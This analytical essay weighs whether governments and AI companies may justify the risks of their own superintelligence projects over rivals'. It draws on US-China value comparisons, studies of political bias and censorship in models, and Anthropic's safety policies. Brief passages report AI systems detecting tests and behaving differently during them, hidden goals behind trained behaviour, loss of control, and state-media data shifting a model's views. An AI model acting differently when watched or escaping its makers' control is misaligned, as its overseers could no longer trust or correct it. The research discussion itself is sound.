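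Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, asks why the argument that small differences in values would ruin the future doesn't apply to people as well. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with a perfect life in a simulation. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, behave much like negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, and the two often read the same blogs. With unlimited power, however, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. If the argument is right, most people may be as dangerous to each other as an AI that wants only to make paperclips.

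Perhaps people would come to agree if they thought about their values for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Or perhaps people's selfish and partisan wants are easy to satisfy, so a ruler with every palace he could use would still have plenty left for everyone else. Carlsmith finds this convenient too, and wonders why the same would not be true of an AI. Yudkowsky's supporters are more impatient, replying that if AI is about to kill everyone, there is no point in arguing over which humans should control it, because it would kill the winners too.

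Carlsmith thinks a great many people would do far better than a paperclip-maximizing AI, both in leaving others alive and in making the future a good place to live. Taken to its limit, the argument that value is fragile implies that people should not trust anyone else with power, or even themselves a year from now, since reading a book or falling in love might slightly change their values. This seems like a good reason to doubt that value is so fragile.

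Even if the value of the future is that fragile, the argument gives little support to national partiality. An American president's values differ from those of most Americans in more than small ways, and two members of the same cabinet may disagree about religion, animals or the point of life. If any such difference would ruin the future, Americans should fear anyone having unlimited power, including their own government. If only large differences would ruin it, a person who expects that result from China's victory has to identify a large difference in values between the Chinese and American governments.

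### The dispute over Chinese and American rule

Opinions vary widely on how much it matters who wins the AI race. The Washington Examiner's *China must not be allowed to win the AI arms race* warns that the contest might determine the fate of the free world, and criticises Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, for saying that it "does not matter" which country wins. Taken literally, Huang's remark implies that the gap between a win by one country and a win by another is zero.

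*Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a LessWrong discussion, contains a more detailed argument. It begins with someone who is a citizen of neither China nor the United States asking why, if AI remains obedient, a system controlled by the Chinese Communist Party should be expected to treat foreigners worse than one controlled by the American government.

Several commenters answer by citing China's record in Xinjiang, Tibet and Hong Kong. Another commenter, more sympathetic to the Chinese government, expects it to share the wealth from AI more equally than the United States, where productivity has grown for decades while workers' wages have stagnated. One of those citing China's record replies that Xi Jinping opposes what he calls "welfarism" and prefers to spend on industry and military strength, even in a recession. The reply seems persuasive, though a leader who thinks generous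 benefits are unaffordable now might change his mind if machines did most of the work.

*Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* bases its best argument for a substantial gap between the two on institutions. The United States has courts, a free press and regular elections, so Americans would get several chances to change course before anything became permanent, while people in China might get none. Even if American leaders are no wiser or kinder than Chinese ones, the argument requires only that voters could remove them, which lowers the chance of lock-in.

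The 2026 essay *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* argues that the gap between a Chinese and an American victory is small. It acknowledges that China already uses AI for repression, but accuses the White House of using AI in illegal wars and to hack other countries, and of being open to mass surveillance. The United States also distributes its wealth very unequally, which the essay takes as a sign of how it would distribute wealth from AI. The essay cites a Gallup poll in which more people around the world disapproved than approved of each country's leadership. Even so, its author, a citizen of an American ally, would probably be happier if the United States won.

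Some readers of the essay think a future American administration would be better than the present one, and one trusts the heads of the AI companies more than the Chinese Communist Party. The author replies that the US government would take control of the companies before they got close to superintelligence, much as it would if private firms were about to build the first nuclear bomb. The author also sees considerable continuity in American foreign policy from one president to the next, which would mean that elections protect foreigners less than they protect Americans.

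Foreigners may learn more from how each country has treated other countries than from how it has treated its own citizens. American governments had respected their own citizens' rights far more than Soviet leaders had, but McMahan judged during the Cold War that they had shown no more concern for people in client states. McMahan asked readers whether they would rather be a dissident in communist Poland or have been one in Iran under the US-backed Shah. A Peruvian might therefore reasonably see a much smaller gap between the rivals than an American does.

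The argument from institutions also assumes that those institutions would survive an American victory. A commenter on *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* thinks this is naive, since people who become president are unusually keen on power and would have the means to keep it permanently. That is too pessimistic to be true of every president, but courts and elections constrain presidents partly because officials and soldiers can refuse unlawful orders, and a president whose AI could do their jobs would be much harder to remove. The difference between American and Chinese rule therefore depends heavily on who within the United States would control the system.

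## Whether the winner's values would in fact prevail

The value gap can justify extra risk only if the winner's values go on to shape the future. An American who expects an American victory to spread free speech and independent courts is counting on six things:

1. An American project finishes first.
2. Its makers keep control of the system.
3. The system gives the United States a lead that other countries cannot overcome.
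4. The United States is still a democracy when it uses that lead.
5. American values enter the system, or at least the orders that people give it.
6. Those values last.

Someone who fears a Chinese victory is counting on a similar chain, with China remaining under its present kind of government.

### Adding transmission to the formula

The formula already covers the first two links, because it compares what happens after one project or the other has finished first, and the risks *p* and *q* include loss of control. The other four are covered by *transmission*, or *t*, the probability that the winning side's values shape what follows if there is no catastrophe. If each of these four links has a two-thirds chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, *t* is only about 0.2.

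Suppose that when transmission fails, a rival's victory turns out just as well as one's own would have. A safe rival victory then scores 1 − *g* with probability *t* and 1 the rest of the time, which averages 1 − *tg*. One's own project does at least as well as the rival's when *p* is no greater than *q* + *tg*(1 − *q*). If the rival's risk is 10%, the highest acceptable own risk is:

| Transmission (*t*) | Value gap of 0.05 | Value gap of 0.5 |
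|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 12.3% | 32.5% |
| 0.2 | 10.9% | 19% |
| 0.05 | 10.2% | 12.3% |

With a gap of 0.5, lowering *t* from 1 to 0.2 lowers the limit from 55% to 19%. When the two risks are equal, the formula still favours one's own project for any *t* above zero, but the preference is a fifth as strong at 0.2 as at 1.

### Finishing first

A real government can only improve its chances of winning, and perhaps not by much. Suppose each project has a 10% risk and racing raises a government's chance of finishing first from 50% to 60%. With a gap of 0.5 and a *t* of 0.2, that improvement would justify adding at most just under one percentage point to the overall risk of extinction.

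Racing might not improve the odds. The three risks that Rendall and colleagues name in their title are losing, war and loss of control. Losing is a risk because at most one side can win, and it may not be the United States. They also worry that American talk of a race could goad China into one.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a state would have to get past three barriers to win: war with its rivals, loss of control, and a dangerous concentration of power at home. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman argue that racing is self-defeating if both assumptions are true.

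War is the first barrier because a nuclear power that expects to lose its ability to retaliate has a reason to attack its rival's data centres and chip factories before the rival finishes. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States could avoid such an attack. China might not understand what was at stake, but then the United States would have little reason to race. The United States might hide its project, but its electricity use, supply chains and researchers' movements would probably reveal it. Or China might think its own chances of winning were good enough that it didn't need to attack, but that would require a race so close that neither side had time to spare for safety. Espionage creates a similar problem, because China keeps up if it can steal the research and has more reason to attack if it can't.

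Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone would attack. Policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over what looks like harmless research. But the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and an attack would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Rendall and colleagues also describe how a race could lead to war even if neither side planned to stop the other. Governments might let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons. Both sides might also enter a crisis expecting to win, because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles.

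### Keeping control

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a state is to lose control of superintelligence, but they argue that a decisive military advantage makes the danger greater. A system that could defeat any army could also defeat its makers' army. To outpace every rival, it would probably have to improve extremely fast, so safety methods that worked on one version might fail on the next.

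If this is right, the winner's values are most likely to prevail when people are least likely to survive. Suppose there is a 20% chance that progress is very fast, in which case each project has a 40% risk of catastrophe and the winner's values have an 80% chance of prevailing if people survive. If progress is slow, the risk is 2.5% and the chance of the values prevailing is 5%. Weighting by the probability of each pace gives an average risk of 10%, as before, and an average chance of prevailing of 20%. But catastrophe removes many of the fast cases, so *t* is only 15% among the cases where people survive. With a gap of 0.5, the highest acceptable risk from one's own project falls from 19% to about 17%.

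A supporter of racing could reply that an American victory would be valuable even without a decisive military advantage. Without one, war and loss of control are less likely, but the victory is also less likely to determine whose values prevail.

### Whether a lead would be decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Katzke and Futerman quote, expects superintelligence to give a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". The usual explanation is that AI would take over AI research and each generation would build a better one. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be visible in coding agents' work for AI developers. They cite William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's forecast that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade unless governments and companies agree to slow down. At ten times the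 normal pace, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of ordinary progress. Some analysts fear that a system so far ahead could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence.

Katzke and Futerman think a lead would be decisive only if it cancelled the other side's nuclear deterrent. It would also have to arrive suddenly, because a rival that saw it coming would copy the system or sabotage it. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks nuclear powers could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other writers they cite expect spies to wipe out any lead. Rendall and colleagues also caution that people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them.

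Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, thinks neither country is likely to gain a decisive lead, since Chinese labs trail American ones by only months. He points out that many of the atomic bomb's developers expected a lasting advantage, but the American monopoly ended after four years. Even during those years, the United States could not impose its values on the Soviet Union. Unlike atomic bombs, however, AI might be able to improve itself, and if it does so faster than other countries can steal or imitate it, a small lead could keep growing.

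A country that is only slightly ahead might still write the rules. Anthropic's *2028* relies on this idea, and it has some historical support. Drexel notes that Britain's industrial lead helped spread its law, language and institutions around the world. He also says that Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech laid the foundation for the International Atomic Energy Agency and made the United States look like the responsible superpower.

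Eisenhower gave that speech four years after the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, so the United States did not need a monopoly to shape the rules. Drexel himself gives much of the credit to diplomacy, and counts America's many allies among its advantages over China. A country that finished a few months behind could still bargain over the rules for AI, as the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons. Winning narrowly therefore seems likely to bring some influence over the rules, but far less than the argument for racing depends on.

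### Whether the winner would stay the same country

The third barrier in *The Manhattan Trap* is the threat to American democracy. If superintelligence gave the United States a decisive advantage over China, it would give whoever controlled it the same advantage over other Americans. That might be a company, a project leader or part of the security services, and any of them could stage a coup much more easily than today. To protect democracy, the system would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, which Katzke and Futerman compare to a soldier's duty to refuse illegal orders. Working out how to build such a system takes time and public scrutiny, and a secret race allows little of either. Rendall and colleagues add that leaders are likely to demand AI that serves their own interests.

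This outcome is not inevitable. The United States built the atomic bomb in secret and kept holding elections. But using the bomb against American democracy would have required the help of many soldiers and officials, which a president with obedient AI systems might not need.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an American victory leads to an American dictatorship as bad as Chinese rule. With the rival's risk still at 10%, a gap of 0.5 and a *t* of 0.2, the highest acceptable risk from the American project falls from 19% to about 15%. A seizure of power by a small group would also change the United States more than China, where a small group already holds power. American values may therefore be less likely to survive an American victory than Chinese values are to survive a Chinese one.

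### Moral values in Chinese and American models

A country's values could reach a superintelligent system through the people who give it orders or through its training. If the system simply does what it is told, it will promote the values of whoever gives the orders, whatever opinions it expresses. If it acts on values it picked up in training, those values may be hard to predict from its country of origin.

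Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two moral surveys to ten Chinese and ten American language models and compared the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. One survey has 36 statements about matters such as care, loyalty and authority. They took 19 questions from the other, about whether actions such as divorce or terrorism can ever be justified. They gave each model the surveys 20 times in English and 20 times in Chinese, and repeated this after telling the model that it was Chinese or American.

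All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the 19 questions, this tilt was about a tenth smaller in Chinese models than in American ones. On the other survey, the researchers found no difference by country of origin unless they gave the models a nationality. Asking in Chinese or telling a model it was Chinese reduced the tilt only slightly. The models and the American respondents were both more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than the Chinese respondents, and less accepting of corporal punishment. Haslett and colleagues suspect that Chinese developers use much the same English text and training methods as American developers, and perhaps also the output of American models.

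These results suggest that a Chinese victory would not automatically spread Chinese views on family life. They reveal little about political values, because the researchers left out questions about political regimes, some of which had no answers from Chinese respondents.

### Political values in Chinese and American models

China has required generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. In Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the five American models less than 3%. The difference was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so general caution or weaker technology cannot fully explain it. The Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate dated from before the rules took effect,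 though they caution that their study cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more tightly controlled test in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the city names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of requests about China and 24% of those about a foreign country. Four American models refused 23% of the requests about China and none of those about the foreign country. The Chinese model Kimi, for example, explained how to organise a petition in a Canadian city but would not help with the same petition in China.

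The Chinese models also refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, compared with 24% of requests merely to express support for it. When Liu and colleagues asked in Chinese, the models distinguished less sharply between China and other countries, but they more often steered people toward official channels instead of refusing outright.

The differences between Chinese and American models therefore seem largest on political organising, where they matter most to the argument about who wins. People who fear a Chinese victory usually worry more about whether anyone could still organise against their rulers than about its effect on attitudes to divorce. The refusals suggest that a government can get the values it insists on into its country's models. The Chinese models refuse requests about China much more often than requests about other countries, which might reassure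 foreigners. But if the Chinese government came to rule other countries, it might want the same restrictions there.

American models also absorb some of Beijing's views, so a government can evidently influence its rival's systems without winning any race. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found 3.1 million documents resembling Chinese state-coordinated media in an open training dataset, or 1.64% of its Chinese-language documents. They then further trained Llama 2, an American model, on 6,400 state-scripted news items. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Multi-part case study on China's media* that the retrained model gave the more Beijing-friendly answer nearly 80% of the time. Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, was more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English in 88% of comparisons.

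### From today's models to more powerful ones

A model's political slant can depend as much on the language of the question as on where the model comes from. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) gave four models, two American and two Chinese, 36,000 writing requests each on 60 political issues. On a measure where 0 means no difference in slant, changing the language produced an average difference of 0.066, and changing the model's country of origin produced 0.056. DeepSeek's share of wholly favourable texts on China-related issues rose from 11% in English to 30% in Chinese, while the share for Llama, an American model, rose from 7% to 17%. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) tested the model with 1,200 questions and found its bias strongest in the simplified Chinese of the mainland and nearly absent in English.

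A model's apparent loyalties also depend on the type of task. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) found regional differences in how models judged political figures. But *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found high agreement between models, and a DeepSeek model marked texts down more than any other model did when told that the author was from China. In Chupilkin's *Geopolitical alignment* (2026), DeepSeek sharply penalised otherwise identical policies for having Chinese or Russian support once it had to justify its scores. A model that changes this easily may have no settled loyalties.

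Even consistent answers would be weak evidence about a superintelligent system. Rendall and colleagues point out that training rewards a system for what it does without revealing why it does it, and that many different goals can produce the same behaviour. A chatbot that praises free speech might have a goal that would lead it to act differently if it had real power. Current systems can also often detect tests, and sometimes behave differently during them.

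Developers can also change a model's values late in its development. *We're Cooked!* (2026) cites research by Bladon and Bent showing that much of a model's geopolitical bias arises in post-training, when developers adjust the behaviour of a model that has already learned from text. A government that took control of a lab could repeat this stage with other aims. Today's American models are therefore a poor guide to the values a future American government would put into a more powerful one.

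### How long the values would last

American engineers designed the internet to be open and hard for any central authority to control. But China turned its part of the network into a powerful tool of surveillance and censorship, sometimes with the help of American companies, and has since exported the technology. Drexel concludes that a technology retains its makers' values only if people keep working to preserve them. AI could also lose its makers' values if other countries can copy and retrain it.

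Values can also outlast the power that spread them. India kept English courts and parliamentary elections after it left the British Empire. An American victory might likewise have a lasting influence even if the American lead soon disappeared, but only if other countries chose to keep what they had adopted.

A superintelligent system that nobody could copy or alter might preserve its values for much longer. But Rendall and colleagues warn that a system that starts with the aims its makers intended may not keep them, especially if it has to compete with powerful systems that have other aims. Permanence would also be an awkward goal for a democracy. The US Constitution can protect free speech and elections against a passing majority, but Americans can still amend it, which they could not do with a system that nobody could alter.

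## What a company may claim for its own project

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete with one another as well as with Chinese companies. Because the three share a country, arguments about citizens and national values hardly apply to the competition among them. If Anthropic and OpenAI each ran a 10% risk of causing extinction, Anthropic would need some other reason to consider its own risk more acceptable.

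### Staff, customers and investors

Companies have special obligations. They owe wages to their staff, a working service to their customers and honest management to their investors. These duties are easier to explain than duties to compatriots because they come from contracts and promises people chose to make. They are also narrower. A baker who has promised a couple a wedding cake owes them the cake, but has no general duty to put their interests ahead of other couples'.

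In the test case, these duties cancel out just as duties to citizens do, because staff, customers and shareholders all die in an extinction whichever company causes it. The company's victory would make a difference to them only if everyone survives. That difference is probably small for customers, who can usually switch to whichever company wins, but investors and staff who own shares could gain enormous sums.

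In ordinary business, people generally accept that a company favors its own shareholders. Two bakeries may compete for each other's customers, and the customers get better bread as a result. But this permission depends on the benefit to everyone else, much as Goodin thinks a state's special duties do. It doesn't allow a baker to win by adding chalk to the flour, and it could hardly allow a company to raise everyone's risk of dying in order to raise its share price. If two companies' projects are equally risky, preferring one's own shareholders seems harmless, but it is a very weak reason for running a 10% risk at all.

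These groups also cannot authorise the risk on other people's behalf. Investors can gamble with their own money, and engineers can accept danger to themselves, but neither can accept that danger for a Kenyan farmer who has never used a chatbot. An elected government has at least a weak claim to speak for its own citizens, but a company has no such claim. Coxon left Anthropic and gave up shares that, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), would have vested two months later, but leaving did not reduce his own exposure to what the company builds.

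OpenAI seems to accept the point about authority. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a June report in which the company argues that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, and that decisions about pace "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". But until governments decide, the labs set the pace by default.

### A mission to benefit humanity

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has a further duty that most companies lack. This legal form lets its directors balance stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company materially affects and a stated public mission, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). That mission is to build advanced AI responsibly and "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026)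 describes the balancing as a requirement and says it could lead some investors to value the stock less.

An extinction caused by Anthropic would materially affect everyone alive. A duty to all of them gives the company a strong reason to avoid causing one, but no reason to prefer a 10% risk from itself to a 10% risk from OpenAI. Its mission gives it no such reason either, if the purpose is to benefit humanity and building AI is only the means. A charity founded to end malaria shouldn't hope that another charity's vaccine fails. If OpenAI were more likely to bring humanity through safely, Anthropic's mission would be a reason to help OpenAI.

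Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of shares. Anthropic describes the trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI. Since April 2026 the trustees have been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. The trustees may well make Anthropic more faithful to its mission, but the people who would die in a catastrophe didn't choose them or the directors.

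### Because it is us, or because we are more careful

People at a company may think it is better if they win for two different reasons. One is simply that it is their company. This reason is partial, and a competitor's staff can hold it with equal justification. The other is that their company is more careful, which means that *p* is lower than *q*. If that is true, even the competitor's staff should hope to lose.

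People at a company that thinks of carefulness as part of its identity can easily confuse caring about safety with wanting to win. Huamani (2026) notes in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Anthropic has presented itself as the more responsible developer ever since its founders left OpenAI in 2021. One way to tell the two motives apart is to ask what the company would do if a competitor turned out to be safer. Someone who cared only about safety would want the competitor to finish first, and might offer it staff or research, so anyone who still wanted to win would have some other motive.

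Outsiders can also check the claim about carefulness, at least roughly, by looking at test results, past accidents, and whether the company delays a launch when its safeguards aren't ready. The reason "because it is us" gives them nothing to check except who is speaking. In the test case, *p* and *q* are equal, so a company that still prefers its own project can't appeal to carefulness. It could say that its leaders would use power better or that its models have better characters, but outsiders could question those claims about values too.

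A company that is more careful than a competitor may also not be much safer. Stanciuc reports that Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon that the company was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". If no company knows how to control a superintelligence, the most careful one may pose nearly the same risk as the others.

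### Amodei's case for Anthropic's existence

In his November essay, Amodei argues that by building AI carefully, Anthropic could "reduce the overall risk from AI" below what it would be if the company didn't exist. This impartial claim is broader than the one about carefulness because it covers the risk from everyone's systems, not just Anthropic's.

Amodei expects most of this to happen through what he calls a Race to the Top. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract good engineers, so competitors have to adopt similar practices or lose people. He tells new recruits to inform the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

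Amodei says that the Race to the Top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and that it works to some extent even if Anthropic isn't the leader. His argument therefore supports Anthropic's existence much more strongly than it supports Anthropic finishing first. He admits a tension, because a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field.

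A short calculation shows what would have to be true. Let *s* be Anthropic's chance of finishing first and *p* its risk of catastrophe if it does. Let *q* be the other companies' risk, and *q*₀ what that risk would have been if Anthropic had never existed. The total risks are:

- with Anthropic: *sp* + (1 − *s*)*q*
- without Anthropic: *q*₀

Suppose *q*₀ is 10%, Anthropic has a 30% chance of finishing first, and its own risk is 8%. Whether it lowers the total then depends on how it affects everyone else:

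| Other companies' risk with Anthropic present (*q*) | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 9% | 8.7% |
| 10% | 9.4% |
| 11% | 10.1% |
| 12% | 10.8% |

If Anthropic has no effect on its competitors, its greater care brings the total risk down to 9.4%. If competition from Anthropic makes them hurry and raises their risk by more than about 0.9 percentage points, the world would have been safer without the company. Because another company wins 70% of the time in this example, Anthropic's influence on its competitors matters more than its own precautions. Anthropic could even justify its existence without being more careful than they are, for example if it led every company, including itself, to lower its risk to 9%, which would make the total 9%.

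There is some evidence that Anthropic's influence is good. In September 2023 it became the first company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. These frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's later retreat from one of its commitments as an excuse to weaken their own.

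The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the harmful influence comes with the good. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he writes that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, which induces others to do both. This might be worth it if the "top" were good enough, but he thinks it is still woefully inadequate, and he points out that Anthropic could set an example from second place.

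Nobody can observe the world without Anthropic, so *q*₀ is a guess. Anthropic's founders might have stayed at OpenAI and made OpenAI more careful, or they might have had little effect there. Amodei says that Anthropic's track record, which includes giving up revenue and parts of its lead, validates the strategy. Those sacrifices are evidence that the company means what it says, but much weaker evidence of what its competitors would have done without it.

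Even if Anthropic's existence has made the world safer so far, the company should justify each new model separately, because a good overall record doesn't justify releasing a dangerous model.

### How safety frameworks treat a rival's risk

AI companies' safety frameworks describe what the companies will do as their models become more dangerous. Some contain clauses about competitors, and these show more precisely than executives' speeches how a company ranks its own risk.

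Williams and Freund report that Anthropic's first framework, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only if AI could help stop it. This exception applies when *q* is far higher than *p*, so it doesn't favour Anthropic's own project, and an impartial observer might well agree with it.

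The second version, from October 2024, was much broader because the competitor no longer had to be malicious or to be threatening imminent catastrophe. If another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without "equivalent" safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, and would then press the US government to regulate the danger. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has a similar clause, but OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and must keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

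The reasoning behind such clauses is that once a competitor has created a danger, a second company adds little to it. This depends on the danger. If a terrorist can already get help designing a virus from one unguarded model, another unguarded model may make little difference. But a second company can add much more to the risk of an accident. If two companies each build a system with an independent 10% chance of escaping control and killing everyone, the combined risk is 19%, nine percentage points higher than with one company.

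In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its framework and dropped its best-known promise. Williams and Freund recount that it had promised not to train or release any model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Semafor reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In the version in force from July, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explains that the old policy limited the risk from its own models regardless of what others did, whereas "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". It argues that if a careful company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

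The old promise gave Anthropic a special reason to avoid causing a catastrophe, even if somebody else would cause one anyway. George, the chemist in Bernard Williams's example, had the same kind of reason to turn down the weapons job. The new policy counts all catastrophes equally, whoever causes them. Neither policy treats a risk as more acceptable because it is Anthropic's. A reckless company could copy the new policy's reasoning word for word, but that reasoning supports Anthropic carrying on only if Anthropic really is safer than the companies that would overtake it, or makes them safer by staying in the race.

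In the policy, Anthropic also makes three commitments about competitors. First, if it is clearly ahead with a "highly capable" model, it will delay as needed until it has "a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained", or until it no longer believes that it has "a significant lead". A highly capable model is roughly one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. Second, if every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make strong arguments for safety, Anthropic will "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", and delay if necessary. Third, if any competitor has a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it "will not necessarily delay" to do so.

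The second commitment implies a strictly impartial ranking, because Anthropic allows itself no more risk than its careful competitors take. The first implies that a risk too high for a company with a comfortable lead can become acceptable when a rival is close behind. Accepting that risk could be impartial if the rival is more dangerous, but the commitment ends when the company loses its lead, even if the rival is just as safe.

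Neither of these covers what may be the most common situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says that it would "strongly consider pausing" even outside the listed cases, but it doesn't promise to. According to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), the company said in the weeks before Amodei's November essay that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. The policy links that threshold to its definition of "highly capable", so these commitments may already matter. But Amodei also wrote that American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so it is hard to see how Anthropic could have clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model.

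Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, and they still think it makes the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They came to see it more favourably, partly because they doubted Anthropic would ever have paused under the old policy. That policy would also have given Anthropic an incentive to claim it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. They think admitting a constraint is better than leaving in place a promise the company wouldn't follow.

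Anthropic has since delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, although none of the three commitments clearly required it to. It did so mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if needed. Constantin adds that the company is moving more than 100 staff to safety work. Six weeks is a significant delay for a company whose lead may be only a few months, so it is some evidence that Anthropic means to be careful, but not that it would wait if a competitor were about to overtake it.

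### Karpf's and Coxon's criticisms

Some critics doubt that a company should make these decisions, however careful it is. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei believes what he says. But Karpf thinks commercial ambition comes first, because Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Karpf describes the plan in Amodei's September essay as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic", and expects the company to revise them if they get in its way.

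Karpf's best example is the plan to place independent evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it. Evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the engineers beside them will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs. If the industry pays the evaluators an engineer's salary, they depend on the people they are supposed to check. Karpf thinks the arrangement would resemble the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron.

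Karpf's point about motives doesn't show that the proposals are bad, because a rule can benefit Anthropic and still be good for everyone. But it does show why outsiders shouldn't take a company's word that it is careful. Amodei's November essay partly answers this objection, though it doesn't mention Karpf. He asks Congress to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and to let states go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they negligently cause, even if they have complied with the new rules. A company that only wanted to regulate itself would have little reason to ask for that.

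Coxon thinks private companies shouldn't decide on their own to develop systems this powerful, and that their safety work, though genuine, is inadequate given the pressure they are under. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". That he saw no such compromise is modest evidence in the company's favour, since he had worked there for only four months. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help people justify pushing ahead.

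If Coxon is right about the paranoia, staff may overestimate *q* and mistake partiality for impartial concern about safety. Neither company immediately answered his charges, according to Huamani, though Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Hubinger, speaking for himself, agreed with Coxon about the danger but defended Anthropic by saying it was trying its best. That is a reason to think well of its staff, but it doesn't answer Coxon's objection that the decision wasn't theirs to make.

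### What Anthropic asks of its own model

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution setting out the values it wants its AI model, Claude, to have. In it, Anthropic asks Claude for very little favouritism toward the company. Claude should take into account legal, financial or reputational harm that its own behaviour could cause Anthropic, because the company is responsible for that behaviour. Otherwise, Anthropic's interests should get no special weight when Claude informs or advises people. If Claude would help a journalist with a critical article about another company, it should give the same help with one about Anthropic.

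Anthropic also says that it doesn't want Claude to value the company's commercial success for its own sake, or to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. It wants Claude to accept its oversight on the grounds that current laws and norms make Anthropic responsible for Claude, not that Anthropic is especially wise. OpenAI could give the same reason for overseeing its own models.

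A model that followed these instructions would have no reason to find a 10% risk from Anthropic more acceptable than the same risk from OpenAI. It could still prefer Anthropic if it believed the company was safer, since Anthropic regards its commercial success as a means to its mission. But Claude would need the same evidence for that belief as anyone else.

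## What happens when every side favours its own project

In the test case, an accident decides which project finishes first, so a government's hope of winning affects nobody. Real governments and companies can act on that hope by hurrying, and their rivals can hurry too. Each side may then do worse, even by its own partial aims, than if neither had favoured its own project.

### How partial aims can defeat themselves

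Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines two strangers who cannot communicate and who each have four children in danger of dying. Each parent can save either one of their own children or three of the other's. Whatever the other parent does, more of a parent's own children survive if that parent saves their own. But if both do this, only one child in each family survives, instead of the three who would have survived if each parent had saved the other's.

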